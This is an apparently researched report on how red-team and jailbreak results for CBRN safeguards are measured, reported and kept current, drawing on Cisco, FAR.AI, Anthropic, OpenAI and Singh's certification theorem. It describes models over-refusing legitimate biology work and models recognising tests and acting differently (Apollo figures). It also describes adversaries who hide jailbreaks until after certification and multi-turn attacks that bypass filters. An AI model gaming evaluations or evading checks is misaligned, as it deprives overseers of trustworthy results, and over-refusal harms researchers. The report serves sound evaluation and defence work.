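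A test that counted expert-level answers as failures would have flagged four domains, while the uplift measure flagged one. This is good evidence that the two measures can disagree, and some evidence that alarming transcripts overstate the danger. It doesn't establish that the model was harmless in the other three domains. In the chemical scenario, for example, the model's help in revising the operational side of a plan came close to the uplift threshold but didn't meet it.

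A study that finds no uplift may also have been too small to detect it. For biology, Gupta and colleagues compared 49 plans written with the model from the start with 90 written without it. Groups of that size have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and less after the team's strict correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving priority to avoiding missed effects over avoiding false alarms, because missing a dangerous effect does more harm. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and to report uncorrected results alongside corrected ones. They also say that researchers who want to claim safety should test directly whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

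Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have worked. Uplift studies are also too slow and expensive to repeat for every change to a classifier. They measure something closer to harm than refusal tests do, and they may be most useful for working out which kinds of answers a refusal test should count as failures. Amazon did something similar when it trained the model against the kinds of radiological help that the study had identified, updated its filters and ran the test again. After these changes, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

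### Refusing too much

Anthropic's 2025 prototype suggests that a system can do well in a red-team test partly by refusing legitimate requests. A refusal rate for harmful requests therefore means little without the refusal rate for legitimate ones.

The people hindered by refusals are often working on defences. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to make their models refuse many biology questions, because drug developers and public-health workers rely on the models.

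An average over all traffic can hide a high flag rate on scientists' questions. Anthropic's 2026 production classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. If 1% of queries were about biology or chemistry and all the flags fell on those, 5% of them would be flagged. Because attackers are rare, even a low error rate can block many more legitimate questions than malicious ones. If one biology question in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block about 100 legitimate questions for each malicious one it stops. Preventing a catastrophe might justify this, but a developer should know that it is making that trade-off.

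Badly chosen test prompts reward a model for refusing requests it should answer. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "harmful" political prompts in the set of 160, they found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The "adult content" prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps.

Test writers can guard against this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. Kumar and colleagues used 180 such pairs, but they ran their attacks on both requests in each pair and reported that a role-play attack doubled the success rate even on the harmless ones. It is unclear what success means for a harmless request. The rate at which each model refused the harmless requests would be more useful.

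Some systems don't fit either category. When Claude Fable 5 hands a biology question to its weaker fallback model, evaluators have to decide whether to count that as a refusal. If they do, they should also count the legitimate questions that Fable 5 hands over as over-refusals.

### The reports of July 2026

In July 2026 the public heard two very different accounts of how well chatbots protect CBRN knowledge. The Wall Street Journal published its investigation on 25 July, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). According to Digital Trends' summary of the investigation, researchers at Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and got potentially dangerous biological answers. Two days later The Next Web ran the story under a headline that added "Attack success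 rates hit 88%" (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). The same month, FAR.AI reported that none of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 88% comes from a report Cisco published in May. It is the success rate of conversational attacks across all kinds of harm, not biological weapons specifically, against one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with its reasoning switched off. The rates for the three chatbots in the Journal's story were lower, at 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5.4, and between 11% and 16% for the Claude models.

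| | Cisco's report, May | Five-turn result, July | FAR.AI's test, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 15, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Subject | All kinds of harm | Biological weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats |
| Attack | Adapts over a conversation | Steers the conversation gradually | Fixed in advance |
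| What counts | The attacker's objective, in one attempt | Potentially dangerous answers | At least 75% of requests in a subject |
| Result | 8% to 88%, depending on the model | Success on all three, with no rate in Digital Trends' account | None on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |

The May report is Cisco's best-documented claim, but it can't support a conclusion about biology. Attack success rates varied from 4% for bomb threats to 61% for murder, so an average over all subjects is a poor estimate for any one of them. Most subjects had only about five attacks per model. Cisco chose its prompts partly because they had high success rates, and it didn't recheck the labels that marked each attack as a success or failure.

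The failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted by attack or by conversation. Cisco reports the share of attacks that succeeded, and its conversations contained nearly five attacks each on average. Claude Opus 4.5's 11% could therefore mean that at least one attack succeeded in anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations, depending on how the successes were spread.

Cisco also tested the underlying models, without the filters that companies add to their products. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, told Help Net Security that such filters reduce the risk without removing it. The July claim is about finished chatbots, so it is more relevant to whether a model refuses requests, but it comes with much less evidence. Without the model versions, the number of attempts and a definition of "potentially dangerous", outsiders can't check the claim or compare it with other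 results.

The Journal also reported evidence from ordinary users. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and experts who later read some of the conversations reportedly found some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges. Unlike a red team's conversations, these come from real use, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many users got such answers and how the Journal chose the conversations.

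The reports are consistent with one another. Cisco's May report didn't cover Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Cisco's researchers had used those two models in July, a model can give a patient user a few dangerous answers when no fixed attack works on three quarters of requests. Chang's statement that no model can fully withstand a persistent enough user is also consistent with FAR.AI's result, since FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt.

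Claims about secret methods are harder to assess. If a well-known jailbreaker says that he has a universal method and won't publish it, his record may make the claim believable, but it is still unverified, and nobody else knows which models the method works on or what he means by "universal". He could prove the claim without publishing if an independent institute wrote new requests, agreed with him beforehand on what would count as success, watched him run the method against a named version of a model, and had specialists grade the answers.

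A verified method of this kind would show that FAR.AI's search had missed something, which its researchers already accept is possible, but their result would be false only if one of their own 1,500 attacks had met the 75% bar. That can't be ruled out in biology, where human reviewers found that the automated judge had missed a third of the successes they checked.

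## Whether a result holds after release

Even a correctly graded result covers only one version of a system and the attacks that particular people tried on it during particular weeks. To conclude that the deployed system also resists attack, a developer has to assume that its safeguards haven't changed since the test and that outside attackers have no better methods than the testers had. The developer also has to assume that the model behaves in use as it did in the test, and that every customer gets the version the testers attacked.

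### The safeguards change

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for cyber attacks. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the Institute had a configuration problem, so the Institute couldn't verify that the final configuration worked. The test didn't cover CBRN weapons, but a CBRN test could easily leave the final safeguards unverified in the same way.

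OpenAI was right to fix the weakness, but the Institute had established only that an earlier version of the safeguards failed. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. It also reports that biology experts got past the model's own refusals, but that the launch configuration blocked the serious jailbreaks they had found. These retests show that the fixes worked against known attacks, but only a new search could show whether another six hours would have produced another jailbreak.

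Developers also loosen safeguards after release. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. That August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement includes no red-team result.

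FAR.AI's July finding that none of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak against Fable 5 therefore applies to the older, broader filter. The new filter may be just as hard to bypass, since Anthropic mostly unblocked everyday health and educational questions and still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. But attackers no longer have to disguise the whole subject of biology, and only testing the new filter with attacks would show how much that helps them.

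Small changes add up too. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. If each retraining had a 1-in-1,000 chance of opening a serious hole, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 31%. Fast patching is still useful, but a developer that relies on it is always running a slightly different system from the one its red team attacked.

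### The suspension of Fable 5

Before Fable 5's launch on 9 June, government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber capabilities. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

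A reported failure of the cyber safeguards seems to have prompted the order. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and argued that the bypass was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. If so, the report doesn't contradict the clean result, which was about universal jailbreaks. The government apparently had a stricter standard for failure than the red teams did.

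Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June. Outside testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong. Strictly speaking, the thousands of hours of testing before launch still apply only to the old safeguards.

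### More attackers, and some who wait

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If a model had 200 million users and one in 100,000 tried to break it, that would be 2,000 people, about 11 times the number of active participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty. If nobody succeeded in a bounty of that size, the success rate could still be as high as 1.6% per person, or about 32 successes among 2,000 people. Most users are probably much less skilled than bounty volunteers, so the real number should be lower, but even one successful user could publish a method.

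After a model is released, people claim to have bypassed its safeguards, and new attack methods appear. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that shortly after Fable 5 launched, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got harmful cyber and chemistry content out of it. Anthropic denies that his examples prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. The UK institute published its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers a year after the company's public demonstration.

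Someone may also have found a bypass before release and kept quiet about it. The developer will fix any bypass reported during testing, so a person who wants to use one has a reason to hide it until the system has been approved and launched. The red team's result would be the same whether or not someone had done this.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a theorem about this kind of patience. An evaluator watches a system, certifies it once it has done well enough, and then stops checking. An adversary who can interfere with the system does nothing until the evaluator issues the certificate, and then begins. Up to that point the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would have shown, so a test that passes unattacked systems will pass this one just as often. The expected number of extra failures afterwards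 is at least

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*)

where *H* is the number of unchecked uses that the certificate allows, *v* is the failure rate while the adversary is active, *p* is the rate without interference, and 1 − *γ* is the minimum chance that the evaluator certifies an unattacked system. With 1,000 uses, failure rates of 50% and 1%, and a 95% chance of certification, the adversary causes about 466 extra failures. A stricter or longer test doesn't reduce this number unless it also turns away more of the systems that nobody is attacking.

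Singh's theorem concerns robots and AI agents that use tools, not refusals. In one experiment, an adversary that waited until after certification caused about two extra security violations for every four banking tasks an agent carried out. A language model in the adversary's role could also infer from unreliable signals whether certification had happened. On average, it put the probability that it had at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

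This reasoning applies in part to a withheld jailbreak, because a person who keeps one secret leaves the test results unchanged, as the theorem requires. But Singh's evaluator only counts failures as they occur, whereas a red team looks for jailbreaks and may find the withheld one. A good search therefore gives some protection against people who wait until release to use a jailbreak, and the formula can't predict how many harmful answers they would get.

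### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In 22.1% of samples, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found clear signs that GPT-5.5 had written about being in a test. The share was 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. It depends heavily on the test. The share was 52% in a test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, and zero when the same test gave no such reason. A model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

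These figures come from tests of deception and sabotage. For CBRN requests, there seems to be no public measurement of how often models recognise a test or whether recognising one changes what they refuse. A model that suspects a test might refuse more readily, which would make it look safer than it is, or it might answer because it concludes that no real attacker is asking. This probably distorts results more for plain harmful requests than for jailbreaks, because a real attacker's jailbreak looks about as artificial as a tester's.

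It should also matter less for simple classifiers, which only sort content and can do little reasoning about who is asking. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, classifiers provided most of the protection. OpenAI's slower classifier reasons about the content, so the same point doesn't apply to it.

A developer could check for test awareness by writing the same request in two forms, one that resembles a test and one that resembles ordinary traffic. OpenAI's cyber evaluations show why real traffic is useful. On synthetic prompts, GPT-5.5 followed policy 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 (97.3%). On prompts from actual use, it followed policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4, so it failed twice as often. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to test awareness. Both sets are deliberately hard, but they contain different requests, and some of the failures may be refusals of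 legitimate work. Still, a developer with only the synthetic prompts would have thought GPT-5.5 was slightly better.

### Different access, different safeguards

A result from a hosted service doesn't carry over to a model whose weights anyone can download. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in an interview that her team had found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards from open-weight models with capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer who publishes weights can no longer update the filters, see how people use the model or withdraw it. If someone discovers a jailbreak a year later, it will keep working on every copy already downloaded.

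Testing an open-weight model's refusals tells a developer little about determined attackers, because they can use a version with the refusals removed. The developer has to show that even this version gives little help. Developers of the strongest hosted models have had to give up this "inability argument", and it is becoming harder to make for open-weight models too. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical biology knowledge.

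Hosted services also increasingly differ between customers. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted users, and Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals models with more permissive safeguards for biology. A failed attack on the public version is no evidence about these versions, whose safety depends much more on keeping unauthorized people out. Testers would learn more about them by trying to enrol under a false identity or take over a member's account.

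### What misuse has shown so far

Real attempts at misuse are the most direct evidence about a deployed system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which biologists evaded the company's regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says the biologists are working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. None of them used Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

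| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily | Blocked the requests, and the researchers' platform began sending such requests to other companies' models |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the researcher used for weeks |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Didn't block it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
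| Animal venoms | Let most of it through, by design |
| Redesigned toxins | Let most of it through, by design |

In the first two cases the classifiers largely worked as Anthropic intended, which supports its claim that they resist misuse in the areas they cover. But the researchers continued their work with weaker or more permissive models, and when Anthropic banned the accounts behind the first platform, its operator returned within days. Bans may therefore delay an organised group much less than they would delay a novice.

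The other three cases fell outside the classifiers' purpose, which is to keep novices from making known weapons. These users were trained scientists, and their work could plausibly have led to medicines. A red team that looks for universal jailbreaks on a list of clearly forbidden questions would not have tested requests like theirs. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't tell such users apart by intent, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. But the bird flu researcher in the second case worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a programme that checked only whether users were genuine scientists might have allowed that work.

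The ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's July investigation were less specialised, and some got detailed answers about poisons and biological weapons. A Ukrainian summary, РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT знає, як створити біологічну зброю?*, reports that OpenAI considered the requests real attempts to get harmful information, mostly about poisons. According to a Romanian summary, Mediafax's *WSJ*, OpenAI didn't alert the authorities about the accounts it banned. People also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok such questions, but it was unclear whether they wanted weapons or were testing the models. If the Journal's account is right, ChatGPT didn't always refuse such requests.

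To calculate a failure rate from cases like these, a developer would need to know how many harmful requests people made and how many got harmful answers. Monitoring supplies neither number. Suppose a developer finds ten cases of harmful help. If its monitoring catches half of all cases, there were about 20, but if it catches 1%, there were about 1,000. Even if the developer knew the total was 20, the failure rate would be 2% if people had made 1,000 harmful requests and 0.002% if they had made a million.

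The known cases are also a poor sample. Anthropic writes that the ones in its report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel. Careful users are the hardest to detect, and the number of detections can rise simply because monitoring has improved. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is closer to a proper count because it covers a defined group and period, but it includes only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions.

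Developers could estimate how much their monitoring misses by having testers pose as malicious users on ordinary accounts, without warning the reviewers. This would measure how often reviewers catch people who behave like the testers, so the testers would have to try as hard as real attackers to avoid detection.

### Keeping a result current

Standing bounties, such as OpenAI's permanent one for biology, keep people searching for bypasses after launch. They also give anyone who has withheld a bypass a reason to report it for the reward, unless they want to use it themselves. But a bounty may not cover every subject. The public programme that Anthropic announced when it brought back Fable 5 takes reports of cyber jailbreaks, and the announcement doesn't mention biology.

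Retesting after every change is practical only if much of it is automated. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computation to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and said it would keep running automated red-teaming throughout deployment. Running the same automated attacks on each new configuration before launch would probably catch many accidental vulnerabilities. Human testers can't repeat a full campaign every day, so a developer needs a rule for when to bring them back. A change that deliberately narrows a filter, such as Anthropic's in August, seems clearly to warrant a new human campaign. Testers should also confirm at the start that they have the configuration that will launch, which might have avoided the problem with GPT-5.5.

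Monitoring has the best theoretical support. Singh's theorem assumes that nobody can withdraw the certificate. If a monitor counts failures and can permanently revoke the certificate, the number of failures above an agreed rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. 100 times as many uses therefore allow about ten times the excess instead of 100 times. In one experiment, a live monitor cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score. The monitor also stopped some tasks from running at all.

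Monitoring refusals is harder, because the monitor has to recognise harmful answers that the classifiers have just missed. It also requires records, and Anthropic originally required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The platform in the first biology case used a service that retained no data, in order to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lets eligible customers use the newer model without data retention until there is a system for storing the records in the customer's own cloud. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic will find it harder to detect a successful jailbreak on those accounts.

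A developer could also put an expiry date on its claim. There is little evidence to guide the choice of date, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original biology classifier after about eight weeks, so a one-year claim about the original system would have stayed in effect for about ten months after the replacement. It would make sense for a claim to expire early if the developer substantially changes the safeguards or someone publishes a working jailbreak.

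In Singh's formula, a shorter period means a smaller *H*, and so fewer extra failures before the next test. But an adversary who stays quiet during each renewal can pass the same test again and resume afterwards, so the yearly total might hardly fall. Expiry helps much more if each renewal uses new testers and methods, or if the developer keeps monitoring between tests. It helps much less with published weights, because people can keep using their copies after the claim lapses.

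## How to report that no failure was found

Readers can't tell whether a claim is out of date unless they know when the test took place and which version of the model the testers attacked. Many published results don't even include the number of attempts.

### What developers report now

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers of advanced models. Only one result in them included both the exact number of trials and the exact number that ended in harm. None of the documents gave enough information to tell how much the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so the review suggests a wide gap in reporting but doesn't measure it precisely.

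Singh audited the zero results reported in documents that eight developers published between January 2025 and August 2026. For each developer, Singh prioritized the earliest document that reported a zero or near-zero result and included a count.

| Developer and model | Reported result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures |
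| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% defect rate for self-harm | Not stated |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Within its threshold | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Below professional capability | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No plausible catastrophic risk enabled | Not stated |
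| Mistral | No qualifying document among 50 news posts | – |

The three zeros reported with counts are weaker evidence than they seem. If Anthropic's four challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the model might still solve up to 53% of such challenges, at 95% confidence. For Google's 13 challenges, the limit would be 21%. OpenAI's ten attempts were all at the same task, so they don't show how the model would do on other tasks. Microsoft's 0% might be rounded down, since 4 failures in 1,000 would also round to 0%.

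The audit can't show how common such reporting is, because it covered only one claim per developer and favoured documents that gave a count. A number missing from the selected claim may appear elsewhere in the developer's publications. Singh hasn't released the excerpts, so nobody else can check the choices. Most of the results also concern what a model can do, not whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic's 2026 classifier results are far better documented than anything in the table, since they list queries and discoveries for each system.

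*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives developers a detailed standard for reporting capability tests in chemistry and biology, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of excellent reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares it with three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, all written before the standard existed. For safeguards, the AI Security Institute offers a template of questions based on its five principles.

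### The missing number in the Claude 2 card

A report can give exact counts and still omit the one that matters. Kaur's example is the 2023 Claude 2 model card, where Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew at least one bad answer, but not how many of the 1,640 sampled answers were bad.

The share of bad answers could therefore be from 0.24% to 1.2%. The card adds that one of the four prompts got past the model's training in about half of its sampled answers. If that means two or three of the five answers, the range is still 0.3% to 1.1%.

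Kaur considers the share of answers that are harmful the relevant figure, which is right for someone who asks once. An attacker who can send the same prompt repeatedly cares more about whether it ever works, and the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer is a better guide to that. A developer should therefore publish both, for instance "harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, and 9 of 1,640 answers in all". Anthropic had already scored all 1,640 answers, so reporting the second number would have taken almost no extra work.

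### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries, which a developer would complete once for each model and category of harm. Most of the entries are statistical, and none covers the testers' hours, their pay, or which safeguards were switched on. A developer could combine the most useful entries with those missing facts.

Suppose 40 people, working separately, each spend 30 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten biology questions, and none succeeds. The table shows what the developer might publish and what it might share only with outside evaluators.

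| Field | Public report | Restricted report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | No tester found one method that got useful answers to at least 8 of 10 biology questions | The reasoning that links this to the threat |
| System and safeguards | Version 4.2 in the consumer app, 3 to 14 March, both classifiers on, account bans off | Classifier thresholds and policy text |
| Attacker represented | One person with jailbreaking experience, no biology training and 30 hours | The full threat model |
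| Requests | Ten questions that outside biologists drew at random from a list of 60 | The questions |
| Trials and dependence | 40 people, one trial each, with no contact between them | Activity logs |
| Testers | 30 hours each at $100 an hour, plus a $20,000 prize; they knew the system's design | Exact instructions and each tester's record |
| Positive control | 9 of 12 similar testers broke last year's version within 30 hours | The methods that worked |
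| Success criterion and judge | Half the detail of an unprotected answer; the judge missed 3 of 50 answers known to be harmful | Marking scheme and graded answers |
| Near-misses | The best tester got 6 answers, and five others got at least 3 | Transcripts |
| Upper bound | 7.2% of similar testers, at 95% confidence | The data and calculation |
| Changes since the test | Output classifier retrained on 20 March; no new search since | Change log |
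| Not covered | Other weapon types, other applications, automated attacks, longer campaigns | Known weaknesses awaiting repair |

A report should state its exact claim alongside a list of what the claim doesn't cover, so that readers don't mistake a narrow result for a broad one. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) includes an invented example of a paper whose title credits refusal training with reducing CBRN risk. The invented paper's main claim is based on 2,400 prompts given to a version of the model with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. The scope statement discloses this, and also that nobody estimated the judge's error rate. Readers can therefore see that the test measured the model's abilities and can't support a claim about what the deployed system refuses.

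The same example describes training that "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%. That is an increase, so "reduces" appears to be a mistake. Readers can spot it only because the example includes both numbers.

The developer should identify the system by a dated configuration as well as a product name. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that model weights, filters, tools, hidden instructions and the choice of which model receives a request can all change under one name. In the entry on changes since the test, the developer should separate reruns of old attacks from new searches for attacks.

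The result applies only to attackers like those described. In the example, it doesn't cover a trained biologist, who might ask better questions and recognise a useful partial answer. Readers also need to know who chose the requests, how they chose them and whether the people who built the safeguards had seen them. Ten questions that the developer picked after watching earlier attacks fail would be a much easier test than ten drawn at random.

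The number of trials should match the unit in the claim. The 40 testers count as 40 trials only because they worked separately. If they had shared a chat group, they might all have followed the same unsuccessful idea, and the bound of 7.2% would be too low. The developer should report any contact between testers, even if it can't calculate how much to correct the bound.

The entry on testers should include the instructions the developer gave them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the type of risk named in the instructions affected the harms found about as much as changing the model did. If the instructions hardly mention biology, the absence of biological failures may be due more to the instructions than to the safeguards.

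The report should give the number of successes and attempts for the positive control, because "our testers have broken earlier systems" could mean nine successes in 12 attempts or nine in 200. It should also state that those testers had the same time and help as the 40 in the main test.

The success criterion and the judge's accuracy are separate matters. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that defines a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, and the test would still be worthless. In the example, the criterion is sensible, but the judge misses about 6% of harmful answers. If the misses are independent and a method gets harmful answers to exactly eight questions, the judge would count all eight only 61% of the time.

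Reporting near-misses helps readers judge how close testers came to succeeding and whether the result depends on where the developer set the threshold. If the best tester got six answers and no one else got more than three, that would suggest a comfortable margin. If a dozen testers got seven, readers would want specialists to check the grading.

### Three versions of one sentence

With the template filled in, the developer can replace the sentence "extensive red-teaming found no universal jailbreak". A version that only reports the count would be:

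> From 3 to 14 March, 40 paid testers each spent 30 hours attacking version 4.2 in our consumer app, with its classifiers on. None found a single method that got useful answers to at least eight of our ten biology questions, and the best method got useful answers to six.

This replaces "extensive" with numbers and "universal" with a definition. It makes no prediction about anybody else. To go further, the developer has to say whom the testers represent:

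> If our testers are a fair sample of people with jailbreaking experience and no biology training, at most 7.2% of such people would find a method of this kind within 30 hours, at 95% confidence.

The bound sounds less impressive than the original sentence, but it is more useful. It allows for as many as 72 out of 1,000 such people being able to break the system in under a week of full-time work. A developer embarrassed by this number needs to recruit more testers rather than describe the result more vaguely.

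A claim about cost could read:

> A typical tester of this kind would need more than 30 hours to find such a method, or over $3,000 of labour at $100 an hour. Nine of 12 similar testers broke last year's version within 30 hours. We don't know how quickly the most skilled attackers would succeed. Once someone publishes a method, others may be able to use it for free.

The evidence for the first sentence is very strong. If half of all such people could succeed within 30 hours, the chance that 40 of them would all fail is about one in a trillion. Their combined 1,200 hours do not show that a jailbreak takes more than 1,200 hours, because no one person worked that long and the best attacker in a larger group might need only ten.

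All three statements describe version 4.2 as it was before 20 March. After retraining the output classifier, the developer should either repeat the search or keep the old date in the sentence.

### Reasons for withholding details

Developers can't publish everything in a restricted report, because working attacks, harmful answers and exact classifier thresholds would help future attackers. But the number of testers, their hours and the dates of the test would help attackers little, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain why published reports so often omit these details.

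Whether to publish separate figures for each subject is a harder decision. If the bound is 2% for biology and 20% for chemistry, attackers who see both figures can concentrate on chemistry. A developer could reasonably hold back the chemistry figure until it has fixed the weakness, as long as it doesn't claim in the meantime that the system resists CBRN requests in general.

The instructions given to testers raise a similar problem. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* accepts that publishing them word for word may risk misuse, depending on the harm and the audience, but argues that safety teams, regulators and reviewers can't interpret the headline numbers without knowing what the testers were told to do. A public summary of the subject, goal and time limit would give other readers most of what they need.

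Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose when they cover jailbreak methods and harmful answers. They do more damage when they also stop testers from saying how long they worked or whether anyone succeeded, as the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty seems to. A developer could exempt those facts, or let testers who think the published summary is wrong tell an outside evaluator in confidence.

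Commercial interest is harder to deal with. A company that publishes a bound of 7.2% may look less safe than a rival whose "extensive" testing involved five people, even though the rival's bound would be 45% if all five failed to break in. Companies gain little by being the first to publish unflattering numbers, which is a good argument for a shared standard. They also need to protect trade secrets, and the AI Security Institute accepts that not everyone involved in an evaluation needs every commercially sensitive detail about the safeguards.

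Choosing which tests to publish can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Suppose a developer runs five independent campaigns, each with a 50% chance of breaking the system. There is a 97% chance that at least one will find no failure, and the developer can write an accurate report about that one alone.

*EvalSafetyGap* describes opposite pressures on academics and companies. Academics who study attacks want to publish striking successes, so their failed attacks may go unpublished. Companies have reason to emphasise the defences they tested and not mention awkward results or attacks they never ran. Counting published papers and system cards therefore won't show how often safeguards fail.

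### Registering the test in advance

Medical researchers deal with selective reporting by registering a trial before it starts. Kaur wants AI developers to do the same, recording the categories of harm, the failure rates they aim to detect, how they will choose the prompts and what result would change their decision. Human red-teamers can't list their attacks in advance, because they adapt to what they see. But the developer can still decide beforehand the number of testers, the hours of testing, what counts as a successful attack and the closing date.

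The plan may contain sensitive questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of a private plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one word of the document changes the code. The developer publishes the code before the test and later shows the plan to a reviewer, who recalculates the code to check that the plan has not changed.

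A matching hash doesn't show that the plan was the only one. A developer could register ten plans, run ten campaigns and reveal the one that went well. To prevent this, it could number its registered plans publicly and account for each one afterwards, including those it abandoned. Even then, it could run an unregistered trial first and register the test only once it expected to pass. *Evaluation Cards* therefore also asks whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting the results.

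Registration can also slow down urgent work. If testers find a serious weakness on the second day, the developer should fix it at once rather than wait for the planned closing date. The developer can then report that the registered test ended in a failure and start a new test on the repaired system.

### Review by outsiders

Outside evaluators can check evidence the public doesn't see, as the AI Security Institute's principles recommend. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, several developers already share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The paper also argues for publishing more detail so that a wider range of experts can suggest improvements.

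Kaur sees independent evaluation as the answer to a conflict of interest that better statistics can't remove. Kaur thinks outsiders should judge whether the test could support the developer's claim and whether the developer reported the test accurately. Kaur also wants independent bodies to control access to some test prompts, which would make it harder for developers to train their models on them.

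A confidential review does little for the public if all it can see is a sentence saying that the review took place. The reviewers could publish their own short statement listing the template fields they checked, the configuration they examined and any part of the developer's claim they don't accept. They should be free to publish it without the developer's approval, apart from a check for dangerous details.

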